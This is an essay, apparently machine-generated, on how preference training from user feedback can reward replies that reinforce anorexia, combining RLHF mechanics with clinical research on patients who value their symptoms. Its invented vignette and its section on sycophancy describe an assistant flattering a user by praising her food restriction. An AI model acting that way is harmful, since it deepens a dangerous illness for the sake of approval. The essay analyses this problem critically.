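# Learning from user feedback when the user values the symptoms of a disorder

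## Preference training, anorexia and the problem between them

Companies train AI assistants partly on user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, emoji reactions, choices between two replies, and continued use. This practice assumes that people approve of replies that are good for them, which is usually true. The assumption can fail when users have anorexia nervosa ("anorexia"), an eating disorder. Many people with anorexia value their symptoms and feel that the illness is part of who they are, so a distressed user may approve of a reply that makes the illness worse.

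Ruth, an invented user, is nineteen and has anorexia. One evening she tells an assistant that she ate less today than yesterday and asks it to tell her she did well. The assistant warmly praises her willpower, and Ruth feels better and presses thumbs-up. If it had instead acknowledged how hard the day sounded, offered no congratulations, and asked whether she could talk to someone she trusted tonight, she would have felt lectured and pressed thumbs-down. Both ratings would have been sincere. The developer's log would contain the conversation, the reply and her rating, recorded as 1 for the praise or 0 for the careful answer.

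### How a rating gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict text, but that alone doesn't make it a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model that has had only this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in three steps. First, they teach it to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference data, which are records of which replies people rated well or chose over others, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts approval as a score. Third, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

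Developers use a reward model because people can't rate every reply. The reward model generalises from the ratings it has, so if Ruth's thumbs-up enters the training data, it slightly raises the scores of similar replies to other people who write similar things.

Preference data come in two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same message and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a win or loss. Lambert points out that the winning reply need not be good, only better than the other, so if both replies praise Ruth for eating less, one of them still wins. The other form is a rating of a single reply, either from one to five or as a thumbs up or down, with no comparison. The log of Ruth's real evening contains nothing about the careful reply because she never saw it.

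According to Lambert, paid workers produce most of the preference data behind the best-known models. They follow written instructions and have no personal stake in the conversation. Some companies also train on the reactions of users, who do have a stake. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' pairwise choices supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict what users would do after a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up, react with a heart, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and in the end used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictors, to help select replies for further training.

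In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers gave users a more direct part by training a reward model on "love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user had left a heart. The researchers did no major filtering of these examples. They used this model with two others, one trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and one trained to detect and penalise harm. In a system like this, the harm model has to keep Ruth's approval from shaping the finished assistant, and it can do so only if the people who trained it counted praise for eating less as harmful.

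Only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those users have an eating disorder, or whether people with eating disorders rate more or less often than everyone else. Both are important for judging the size of the problem.

Current assistants also learn from more than user ratings. Developers now write down principles and have AI models generate training data from them. In one version, Constitutional AI, a model reads two replies and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and its choice replaces a human rating. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at under a cent, which explains much of the method's appeal. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's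 Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, plays a "crucial role" in training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, still describe human feedback as central to training, and warn that most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term.

User ratings are one signal among several, and outsiders can rarely tell how much weight developers give them. European rules require developers to disclose whether they trained a model on users' interactions with their products, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it did, and that chats users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether the rating itself serves as a label or only the chat is added to the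 training data.

Developers also test for problems roughly like Ruth's. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through the company's API, responded harmlessly to about 96% of single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, and refused none of the harmless questions about food and health in the same test set. This result makes it hard to argue that current models generally give the praise Ruth wanted. But the test measured a finished model, shaped by all of its training signals together, so user approval could still have pushed the model toward reinforcing disordered eating during training.

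### Anorexia and the sense of self

*Recent developments in treatments for eating disorders* summarises the three features that define anorexia in the current American diagnostic manual. The person persistently eats too little for their body's needs and reaches a significantly low weight. They intensely fear gaining weight, or keep acting in ways that prevent it. They also experience their own weight or shape in a distorted way. *Weight Trajectories During Inpatient Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa* puts the lifetime prevalence of anorexia at about 1.4% for women and 0.2% for men. Eating disorders as a group most often begin in adolescence, at a median age of fifteen and a half. *Changes in and Remission of Body Weight and Eating Disorder Psychopathology* cites a meta-analysis in which only 45% of patients recovered and 23% took a chronic course.

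Anorexia is also one of the deadliest psychiatric disorders. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 studies and found about five times as many deaths as expected among people of the same age and sex (a ratio of 5.06, 95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). Suicide accounted for 21% of deaths and heart problems for 19%. The ratio may overstate the risk in milder cases, since most of the studies followed patients of specialist clinics and the analysis left out studies in which nobody died.

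Patients with anorexia often don't want to be rid of it, or not wholly, even though it is so dangerous. Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017) report in *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* that patients rarely seek treatment on their own initiative, and that between 20% and 51% of inpatients and between 23% and 73% of outpatients leave before it ends. They argue that this is partly because anorexia is ego-syntonic, which means that the person feels it fits their own values and identity. The opposite is ego-dystonic, which means felt as alien or unwanted. The usual example is an obsession in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a recurring, intrusive thought that the person would gladly be rid of.

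*How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* describes how someone who prizes discipline may experience severe restriction as discipline, and the resulting low weight as tangible proof of it. To that person, the symptom looks like an achievement. Ruth's request makes sense in this light because she is asking for recognition of something she worked at, and she takes the assistant's praise as that recognition.

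The label "ego-syntonic" has critics, including Asaria (2023), who has had anorexia. *‘Terminal anorexia’* calls the label reductionist and says that the syntonic and dystonic sides intertwine too closely for any theory to separate them neatly. Asaria describes the experience as a "bully-friend". Someone with anorexia may feel that it relieves distress, but needing relief is different from wanting the illness. Clinical research offers considerable support for this objection. Gregertsen and colleagues themselves describe marked ambivalence, in which patients have strong reasons both for keeping the disorder and for recovering, often at the same time. The term is still useful for describing the part of the experience that makes a thumbs-up likely, as long as nobody takes it to describe a patient's whole mind.

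This pattern has been studied most in anorexia, but it also appears in other eating disorders. In interviews for *A way of relating to life; myself and others*, people with bulimia and binge-eating disorder described the illness as part of themselves, although some clinicians expect those disorders to feel less like part of the person than anorexia does.

### Other ways for feedback to go wrong

Ruth's thumbs-up makes the reply an approved but harmful one, meaning that the user rates it well although it supports the disorder. Her feedback doesn't quite fit any of the kinds of bad feedback that engineers already know. This matters because the standard remedies depend on which kind it is.

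Careless rating is the most familiar source of error in user feedback. People hit the wrong icon, skim, or rate the fortieth reply of the afternoon without thinking. These errors go in all directions, so collecting more ratings dilutes them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise but low bias. That rule plausibly fails for users who value their symptoms. Their approvals would be biased in the same direction, so collecting more of them would only teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

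Users also approve of wrong answers out of ignorance. A user may approve of a confident explanation of tax law because they can't spot the mistake in it. The label changes if someone shows them the mistake or a tax lawyer does the rating. Ruth may know the medical risks of anorexia better than most raters do, but her grasp of them may still be incomplete. Gregertsen and colleagues note that patients may acknowledge the dangers without believing that their own case is severe enough to put them at risk. This makes the boundary with ignorance a bit blurry, but Ruth isn't missing a fact that a pop-up could supply before she presses the button.

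Malicious raters try to corrupt the model and may have no use for the replies they vote up. A developer who finds such an account can reasonably discard everything it submitted. Ruth has no such aim, and her judgement of an explanation of photosynthesis or a draft cover letter is as good as anyone's. Discarding those ratings because she is ill would be wasteful and unfair.

The most similar problem is the one caused by people's ordinary liking for flattery. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The praise Ruth received is sycophantic by this definition, so the two problems overlap. But many descriptions of sycophancy, including Lambert's, focus on replies that please the user by being less truthful, and an obvious countermeasure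 is to check replies against the facts. The praise for Ruth might pass such a check, because she did show willpower. The reply is harmful because of the act it praises and the person it is addressed to.

The user's goals differ too. Someone who enjoys hearing that their mediocre poem is brilliant usually also wants to write good poems, and would readily say so. The praise works against that goal, so they can see the point of an honest critique even if it stings. But the compliment Ruth receives that evening fits the goal she has in mind. If the assistant appeals to what she "really" wants, it appeals to something she may not feel just then, or may feel and resent.

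The remaining case is a user who understands the reply and means her rating, but is still poorly served by the reply. This case raises three questions. The first is whether her approval is a considered endorsement, a moment of relief or one side of her ambivalence, and whose view should count if Ruth would judge the reply differently later. The second is how her rating affects training, where it is one among millions and is weighed against paid raters, safety models and written principles. The third is what developers can do about such ratings, whether by removing them, changing how much they count or replacing them with another judgement, without ceasing to listen to people because they are ill.

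## What people with anorexia value in their symptoms and what they resent

The meaning of Ruth's thumbs-up depends partly on what she gets from the illness. Clinical researchers have asked people with anorexia about this since the 1990s. Patients name real benefits, and looking thin is often not the main one. The same patients usually name serious drawbacks too.

### Letters and interviews

In a study published in 1999 by the psychologist Lucy Serpell and colleagues, 18 patients at an eating disorders unit each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy. The researchers sorted the statements in the letters into themes. According to a summary in Eating Disorders Review (1999), almost all the patients described anorexia as a kind of guardian, and about half of the favourable statements were about feeling safe and protected. Patients also wrote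 that it made them feel in control, more attractive, or special.

The same 18 people also wrote the hostile letters. Gregertsen and colleagues report in their review that patients felt the illness had tricked them with false promises. They hated it and were frustrated at constantly battling it. They had lost friends and career prospects, and they knew they had hurt their families. Many were tired of thinking about food. Some valued anorexia because it kept painful feelings away but also complained that it stifled their emotions, so the same effect appeared in both letters. When another team repeated the exercise with 27 adolescents, the younger patients put more value on feeling looked after but also felt more strongly that the illness had fooled them.

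In Norway, Ragnfrid Nordbø and colleagues interviewed 18 women aged 20 to 34 about what their anorexia meant to them. Psykologtidsskriftet's *Meningen med anoreksi* (2011), a notice of Nordbø's doctoral thesis, lists the women's eight motives as security, inner strength, avoiding negative feelings, a new identity, greater confidence, prompting care from others, communicating that something was wrong and, for some, a wish to die. Gregertsen and colleagues report that nine of the women described strength and mastery, eight confidence, five care from others and three a new identity. These counts include only women who raised a theme in conversation, so they are a poor guide to how common each motive is among patients generally.

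Appearance was notably absent from those interviews, although some of the women said they felt more worthy of compliments. In Serpell's letters, it was either an overwhelming motive or missing. Spriggs, Douglass and colleagues (2021) heard a similar account from eleven women with experience of anorexia, in focus groups held to plan the drug trial described in *Study Protocol for "Psilocybin as a Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa"*. The women feared losing their control and their sense of who they were. Gregertsen and colleagues describe a study, then unpublished, in which healthy students answered a questionnaire as they imagined someone with anorexia would. The students overestimated how much patients value looks and fitness, and underestimated how much patients suffer. Ruth's request fits the patients' account better than the students', since the assistant could praise her willpower without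 mentioning her body.

In *Reluctance to Recover in Anorexia Nervosa*, Nordbø, Espeset and colleagues studied what interferes with patients' wish to get well. They interviewed 36 women from four Norwegian clinics, most of them outpatients, and found seven kinds of obstacle. Twenty-seven of the women described "appreciating the benefits", meaning that the good side of the illness sometimes outweighed the bad and weakened their wish to recover. Some said anorexia was the one area of life where they could always succeed, even when they were failing everywhere else.

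All of these people were or had been in contact with clinics, and they may have understated their enthusiasm for the illness to researchers. Williams and Reid, in *Understanding the Experience of Ambivalence in Anorexia Nervosa*, sought people with less reason to do so. They recruited 13 women and one man through pro-anorexia websites, where users can speak well of the illness without being judged. Most joined a five-week anonymous online discussion group, and two answered the same questions by email.

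All 14 participants said they wanted to keep their anorexia, yet three also said they wanted to recover, and five wanted treatment. They described anorexia as a tool for coping, for achieving something and for feeling safe, and one believed that thinness would fix everything. They also called it a disease and compared it to cancer. One participant wrote, using the sites' nickname for the illness, "Ana is my friend, my foe, I love, yet hate her." Williams and Reid trace much of this conflict to control. Participants began restricting to feel in control of something, but later found that they couldn't control the restriction. They saw the illness as a friend when they felt in control and as an enemy when they didn't.

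The sample is tiny and unusual, and the researchers didn't ask how long anyone had been ill. But the same mixture of attitudes appears in many other studies. Bryant et al. (2022) reviewed 53 qualitative studies covering 1,557 participants. The most common themes included fear, avoidance, anorexia as a protector and anorexia as intertwined with identity. Internal conflict about the illness was one of six broader themes.

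### Measuring the pros and cons

Interviews can establish that patients hold both attitudes, but researchers needed a questionnaire to test whether sicker patients hold them differently. Serpell, Teasdale and colleagues (2004), in *The development of the P‐CAN*, turned the themes of the letters into the Pros and Cons of Anorexia Nervosa scale, which asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 50 statements. They gave it to 233 women and found ten groups of statements that tended to get similar answers. Six groups concern benefits: safety and structure, appearance, fitness, feeling special or skilled, communicating distress, and effects on fertility and sexuality. The other four concern drawbacks: feeling trapped, guilt, hatred of the illness, and stifled emotions.

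Gregertsen and colleagues report that, among the 233 women, those who believed more strongly in the benefits of anorexia tended to be more severely ill, as measured by the drive to be thin and dissatisfaction with one's body. The costs showed no such link. People cite this result when they say that what distinguishes the sickest patients is how much they value anorexia. In *Assessing motivation to change in eating disorders*, Hoetzel, von Brachel and colleagues (2013) add that women with worse symptoms tended to score lower on one of the cost scales, hatred of the illness.

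This finding calls for caution because most of the women came from a register of volunteers, and the researchers had no diagnostic information for the majority. Part of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questions, since someone who agrees that anorexia improves their appearance will probably score high on a measure of the drive to be thin. "Severe" here refers to thoughts and feelings about eating, weight and shape. The scale's scores were unrelated to weight relative to height, so the result doesn't show that the people in most immediate physical danger value the illness most.

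The finding about costs was also not found in other samples. Hoetzel and colleagues describe a separate study of 48 adolescents in which sicker patients saw both more benefits and more costs in their illness. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the pros and cons*, found the same in 207 Chinese adults, 12 of them men. The correlation with eating disorder symptoms was 0.279 for benefits and 0.240 for costs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

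These correlations show a real tendency, but they are far too weak to judge an individual by. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.279 means that when you pick two participants at random, the one with worse symptoms will also value anorexia more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the Chinese study, benefit scores and cost scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.09), so valuing anorexia was not simply the opposite of resenting it. A high benefit score reveals next to nothing about whether the person also feels trapped, and a user's thumbs-up for praise may reveal just as little.

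The other result concerns the statement "Anorexia helps me to control my emotions." The British developers of the scale had counted agreement with it as a complaint because it grouped with statements about stifled feelings, but in China it grouped with the benefits. Han and colleagues suggest that a culture which prizes emotional restraint may explain the difference. People can agree with the same description of the illness as praise or as criticism, and you can't tell which from their agreement alone.

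### What changes when someone considers recovery

Psychologists often describe change in four stages: precontemplation (not thinking about changing), contemplation (thinking about it), action (having begun to change) and maintenance (trying not to relapse). Decisional balance is how a person weighs a behaviour's advantages against its disadvantages. Gregertsen and colleagues summarise research that found a consistent pattern in how this balance shifts across smoking, cocaine use, exercise and several other behaviours. People saw more disadvantages in the old behaviour as they began to think about change, but its advantages faded only as they moved from thinking to acting.

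Researchers in Canada built a decisional balance scale for anorexia, with separate scores for burdens, benefits and "functional avoidance", which means using the illness to avoid dealing with other problems. They compared patients who didn't want to change with patients who were seriously considering recovery. Those considering recovery reported more burdens and saw more clearly how the illness helped them avoid things, but they did not report fewer benefits.

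A patient can move toward wanting recovery and still find as much to like in anorexia as before. The comparison covered only people who hadn't yet begun to change, so the benefits might still fade later, as they do for smokers. Han and colleagues' results point in a similar direction. In their sample, motivation for treatment correlated more strongly with the drawbacks of anorexia (0.499) than with its benefits (−0.233), so how bad the illness feels seems to be a better clue to whether someone wants help than how good it feels.

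This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the 27 women who told Nordbø's team that the benefits weakened their wish to recover. Both could be true if the benefits hold everyone back about equally and differences in the costs determine who starts to consider recovery. The evidence isn't good enough to settle this, because the questionnaire studies compared different people at one point in time and didn't follow them as they changed.

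In *Patient‐Related Factors Influencing Motivation to Change in Adolescents With First‐Onset Anorexia Nervosa*, the severity of eating disorder symptoms was the factor most closely associated with low motivation to change, ahead of depression and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The adolescents were in their first episode, so years of habit can't fully explain their low motivation.

### Valuing the illness, valuing parts of it, and doubting recovery

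The term "ego-syntonic" can lump together several attitudes that have different consequences. The clearest evidence for separating them comes from *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, which interviewed eight women at two London services about what mattered to them in life and how anorexia fitted with it.

All eight participants said that anorexia expressed some of their principles, such as self-control or hard work. Seven also said that it damaged other things they valued, above all friendships and family. So they mostly valued certain effects of the illness. One participant, whom the researchers call April, wanted to keep the confidence that came with a thinner body but be rid of the danger. Another, Sophie, wished for an eating disorder without the risk of death, but no such form of anorexia exists.

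Some people seem to value anorexia as a whole, at least when they describe it. The strongest statement of identification with the disorder in these studies comes from Jack, the one man in Williams and Reid's study, who wrote that anorexia was his life and who he was. But he also described it as a serious disease that kills people without treatment, and he was in treatment at the time.

A person may be ambivalent about recovery, or even dread it, without valuing the illness much. Seven of the eight London women said that they wanted to recover. Several felt powerless against anorexia, and the researchers concluded that their hesitation came more from doubting that recovery was achievable than from not wanting it. In focus groups run by Spriggs and colleagues, women said they were willing to get better but unable or not ready to. Patients in Nordbø's thesis could instead wish to be well without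 wanting to change what they did. Psykologtidsskriftet reports that the wish to get well weakened when patients felt judged.

Sophie described the conflict as one between two parts of herself. One part could see that she was dying and that the situation was ridiculous, while the other was saying "that's good – keep going – well done". Ruth asked the assistant to say almost exactly this. Its praise repeated, from a friendly outside source, what one side of a patient like Sophie already hears, so that side would naturally approve.

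### What a rating would capture

None of these researchers asked patients to rate a chatbot's replies, so applying their findings to user feedback is an inference. It seems reasonable, but the size of the effects is unknown.

Serpell's patients wrote two sincere but contradictory letters because the researchers asked for both. A rating in a chat log is more like one of those letters. Ruth asked for congratulations on eating less, so her thumbs-up reflected what she values in the illness. Suppose that a week later she writes that she is sick of thinking about food and misses her friends. She might now find praise for her willpower obtuse and approve of a reply that took her complaint seriously. Both ratings would be honest, but a developer who had only one couldn't infer the other.

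People's answers depend on when they are asked as well as on the wording. One of Williams and Reid's participants sometimes hated anorexia so much that she wished she could end it, and at other times couldn't imagine herself without it. Another described the same swing from one day to the next. But the approval is more than a passing mood. When 30 of Han and colleagues' participants took the questionnaire again one to three weeks later, their benefit scores were very stable (a correlation of 0.91 between the two occasions), and their cost scores were somewhat less so (0.70). With 30 people, the difference is only suggestive. If it's real, Ruth will like the praise whenever she opens the app, while her resentment of the illness will vary more.

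Users seem unlikely to rate answers equally often when they value their symptoms and when they resent them, because they choose when to write and what to ask. If they did, their feedback would look contradictory, and a developer might notice. *Motives for using social networking sites* cites tentative evidence from earlier interviews that people with eating disorders who were less ready to change used social media to look for information on diets and exercise, while those who were more ready wanted to support others. If people use assistants in the same way, requests for help with losing weight will come disproportionately from the users most attached to their symptoms, who will then supply most of the ratings on the answers.

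The severity findings add to the worry because if sicker people value the benefits of anorexia more, they may also give higher ratings to replies that affirm those benefits. The reward model would then learn most from the users at greatest risk of harm from such replies. This is the least certain part of the inference. The correlation is weak, sicker users may also resent the illness more, and none of these studies tested whether people who agree with a statement on a questionnaire also give good ratings to chat replies that affirm it. Very ill users might also rate replies less often, which would reduce their influence.

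Five of the women in Nordbø's first study valued the care that their illness drew from other people. A user like them might give a reply a thumbs-up because it expresses worry. The reply could still be good, but her rating wouldn't show that it had helped her toward recovery.

When researchers ask about the bad side of the illness, people with anorexia, including those on pro-anorexia sites, describe being lonely, exhausted and frightened of dying. An assistant that responds well to those complaints could earn sincere approval from the same users who would reward praise for restriction. A thumbs-up from these users therefore does not always mark a bad reply. Although the log records every approval as 1, some favour the illness and others favour the person's wish to be free of it.

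### How far the pattern extends

People with bulimia, who binge and then try to compensate for it, seem to value their disorder less than people with anorexia do. *The pros and cons of change in individuals with eating disorders* (2006) extended the pros and cons scale to cover bulimia. People with anorexia scored higher than people with bulimia on five of its subscales. Of the five, which Hoetzel and colleagues list, four concern benefits: safety and structure, feeling special, fitness, and effects on fertility and sexuality. The fifth concerns a drawback, guilt. The bulimia group scored higher on one benefit, being able to eat and stay slim.

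A recent review, *Understanding Pride in Eating Disorders and Disordered Eating Behaviors*, finds that pride is relevant mainly to anorexia, while disorders that involve overeating are linked more to shame and guilt. Patients draw the same contrast in *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* (Serpico, Petrolini and Camporesi, 2026), which collects accounts from people who rank anorexia above bulimia and who experienced a change of diagnosis from anorexia to bulimia as a loss. One woman described intense shame, guilt and failure.

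The diagnosis is at best a rough guide to what a person values, and the particular symptom may matter more. According to Serpico and colleagues, about a third of people with anorexia move to a diagnosis of bulimia, most often within the first five years. Some people value bingeing as a release after long periods of starvation or a way to fill an emptiness. Hoetzel and colleagues report that patients were almost uniformly motivated to stop bingeing and much less motivated to stop restricting. The same person might therefore welcome an assistant's advice against one symptom and resent its advice against another.

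Scores on the extended pros and cons scale did not differ between people with anorexia who only restrict and those who also binge or purge. But *The roles of autonomous motivation and self-compassion* cites a study in which patients who only restrict had less motivation of their own for treatment than patients who binge and purge. The two groups may value the illness equally and still differ in how much they want to recover.

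Most of this evidence comes from people in treatment, but many people who talk to an assistant about food have never seen a specialist. *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* (Liu, Hay and Conti, 2022) studied 56 people who had symptoms of various eating disorders but had never had treatment. Asked why, 11 (about 20%) gave answers that showed they valued their symptoms or didn't want to lose them. Fifteen mentioned stigma or a lack of support, and five thought they weren't ill enough. The question was open-ended, so others may have valued their symptoms without mentioning it. Still, some users with an eating disorder may not be attached to it the way Ruth is. Someone who avoids treatment because they feel undeserving might reward a reply that tells them they aren't really ill, which is harmful for a different reason.

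The letters and interviews described here come overwhelmingly from women, with Jack an exception, and Han and colleagues' much larger sample was 94% female. Men with anorexia may value different things about the disorder, so these studies are not a sound basis for conclusions about them.

Outside eating disorders, the closest parallels are probably mania and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. During a manic episode, a person may enjoy the energy and confidence, not see them as signs of illness, and approve of a reply that encourages a reckless plan. But mania comes in episodes, so the same person may be appalled by that reply a month later. Obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, which is distinct from obsessive-compulsive disorder, involves lasting perfectionism and rigidity that the person often sees as proper standards. These traits don't come in episodes, so such a user might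 approve of help with a punishing work schedule for years. The figures from anorexia can't be applied to either condition.

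## Present approval, later judgement and whose view should count

Ruth approved of the praise she received, so anyone who calls it harmful is relying on some standard other than her approval. The main candidates are what she prefers now, what she wants to want, what is good for her health, and what she would think of the reply later.

### Four possible standards

A thumbs-up comes closest to recording present preference. The main advantage of this standard is that nobody else has to decide what is good for Ruth. She may be wrong about that, but so may the engineers, who know far less about her life. The comfort she felt that evening was also real and deserves some weight. But an ambivalent person has no single preference to defer to, so a developer who relies on Ruth's ratings ends up following whichever preference she has more often when she opens the app.

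The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to rank a person's conflicting desires in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish to stop craving cigarettes. Frankfurt cared most about cases in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling drug addict takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean. A willing addict also takes the drug, but he is happy with the craving and would try to revive it if it faded, so he is acting on a desire he wants to act on.

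If Ruth presses thumbs-up while wishing she didn't need that kind of praise, Frankfurt's distinction gives a reason to discount the rating that doesn't depend on anyone else's values. But if she is proud of her discipline and wants to go on wanting it, she resembles the willing addict, and Frankfurt's test supports her approval. Ego-syntonic symptoms are often like this, so the test helps least with the users who are most attached to their illness. Critics of Frankfurt also often object that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and in this case the illness could have produced it too.

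Health is a standard that doesn't change with Ruth's mood, since malnutrition damages her body whether or not she endorses it. But clinicians and patients often disagree about what getting better means. Serpico and colleagues contrast narrow definitions of recovery, which focus on weight and the absence of symptoms, with broader ones that include being able to live a meaningful life. Patients often reject the narrow definitions. These can also miss continuing illness, because studies of recovery rarely track changes of diagnosis and may count someone as recovered from one eating disorder when they have developed another. People also reasonably care about things other than health, so a doctor can tell a mountaineer how dangerous a climb is but not whether it is worth the danger.

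Reflective judgement means what Ruth would say about the reply later, when she is informed and less affected by the illness. This keeps her as the judge while allowing that she might be wrong tonight. Time alone isn't enough, because if her illness deepened, she might be even more grateful for the praise next year. The standard assumes that the illness distorts judgement, so it relies partly on the health standard. It relies on it less if the signs of good judgement don't presuppose the answer. These could include whether her opinion is stable from week to week, whether she still holds it after learning the consequences, and whether it fits with other things she cares about.

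### How often people change their minds

Some people with anorexia change their minds about needing treatment, and reflective judgement would be of little practical use if they never did. Clausen (2020), in *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, reports that 41% of patients who rejected the need for admission had accepted it two weeks later. The figure comes from Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), who asked 139 patients in an American eating disorders programme whether they believed they needed to be in hospital, in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*. On admission, 46 patients did not say that they did, and 20 of them (43%) had changed their answer after two weeks. The 41% covers only those with anorexia, 14 of 34. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 58%.

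Some of these patients were merely unsure whether they needed admission. The group included everyone who answered 3 or below on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"). All the adults had entered voluntarily, so they are a poor guide to people who refuse outright. The change was much more common among adults (17 of 30) than among under-18s (3 of 16). Across the whole sample, the average answer rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. Some of the apparent changes of mind may be due to chance, because some people selected for low answers will answer higher when asked again, even if their views haven't changed.

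A study of general psychiatric patients better tests whether such changes are due to chance. In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999) interviewed patients on admission and again about a month after discharge. Of the 64 who first said they didn't need hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who first said they needed it switched the other way. If the changes had been random, about as many patients would have switched in each direction, so most of this shift seems real. The researchers suggest that some patients may have been ambivalent all along and became more willing to admit it once nobody was pressing them. This seems especially plausible for anorexia.

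People can also change their minds while their symptoms persist. Hillen, Dempfle and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation to change and perceptions of the admission process*, followed 40 adolescents with anorexia through treatment lasting an average of 15 weeks. Their motivation to change rose by about one stage on a five-stage scale, but their scores for eating disorder symptoms, including the drive to be thin, did not fall significantly. If Ruth came to regret the praise after treatment, she might still feel much of what made her want it.

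Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, asked more directly whose judgement should prevail. They interviewed 29 young women, aged 15 to 26, who had anorexia or had recently had it. Only two had ever been under a formal compulsory treatment order, but 15 described losing their freedom to choose in some way, for example through threats of compulsory admission. All 29 thought it was right to impose treatment when necessary to save a life. Many had resisted treatment and were grateful for it in hindsight. One hated to think that people might have left her alone "just because I said 'no'".

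The women disagreed about compulsory treatment when life was not at risk. Two thought early compulsion could prevent years of suffering. Most thought recovery needed the patient's cooperation and that compulsion could do harm. The researchers recruited participants through treatment centres, so people who had left treatment for good were probably underrepresented. The agreement about saving life might be less complete among them. The interviews support giving later judgement some authority when the danger is extreme, but they give much less support to overriding a patient whenever clinicians think it would help her recover.

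### Reasoning well from altered values

Doctors normally let an adult refuse treatment, even unwisely, if she has the capacity to make the decision, also called competence. Researchers most often test this with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview that examines whether the patient understands the relevant information, can reason about it, appreciates how it applies to her own case, and can express a choice. *But I Don't Feel It* credits Tan and her colleagues with the first use of this test in anorexia, in 2006.

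Tan, Tony Hope and their co-authors argue that a patient can do well on such a test and still not be competent to refuse. A patient may understand that treatment would probably save her life and make her gain weight. To weigh these outcomes, she has to decide how much each is worth to her. If she values thinness above survival, she can conclude that she should refuse without making any error in reasoning. But if anorexia produced that value, in their view, the illness has shaped her decision in a way that a test of her reasoning won't detect. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, summarises Tan's position as holding that these values belong to the disorder and not to the person.

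The argument applies readily to Ruth. She can understand every word of the praise, know the medical risks, and rate similar replies consistently for months. Developers could easily take this as evidence that her approval is sound, because careful raters normally do the same.

Like values, anxiety and inner conflict can make feedback hard to interpret. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, argue from detailed interviews that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that her real reasons for a decision differ from the ones she gives. They also describe inner conflict that makes preferences and beliefs unstable. If they are right, asking Ruth why she pressed thumbs-up might not reveal her real reason.

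The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) summarises the same research group's work on authenticity, the question of which wishes are really a person's own. The group interviewed 29 women, and almost all of them brought up a "real" self without being asked. Many saw anorexia as separate from who they really were. One described her illness and the real her as two halves in "a constant battle".

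The researchers cautiously concluded that an inauthentic wish gave clinicians grounds for not simply going along with a patient's refusal. They did not think it was the same as a lack of capacity, or that it could justify overriding the refusal. They recommended tracking the patient's views over time, and suggested that it might be right to override her if the conflict persisted. This position depends on the patient's own divided testimony, so it is easier to defend than the claim that doctors can tell which of her values are real.

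### The case for taking approval at face value

People's values change for many reasons. Parents come to care less about their careers, converts give up pleasures they used to enjoy, and someone who has had a heart attack may become much more cautious. Disease caused the last change, but people don't generally think that this makes the caution inauthentic. So showing that anorexia caused a value isn't enough to show that the value is inauthentic. The critic of Ruth's approval must also object to the value itself.

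*The ability to value* makes this objection, arguing that clinicians violate value neutrality when they judge a person incapable because of what she values, since it isn't their place to decide which values are correct. The paper proposes adding the ability to value to the criteria for capacity, which moves attention away from the content of a person's values. It also points out that having conflicting values isn't unusual.

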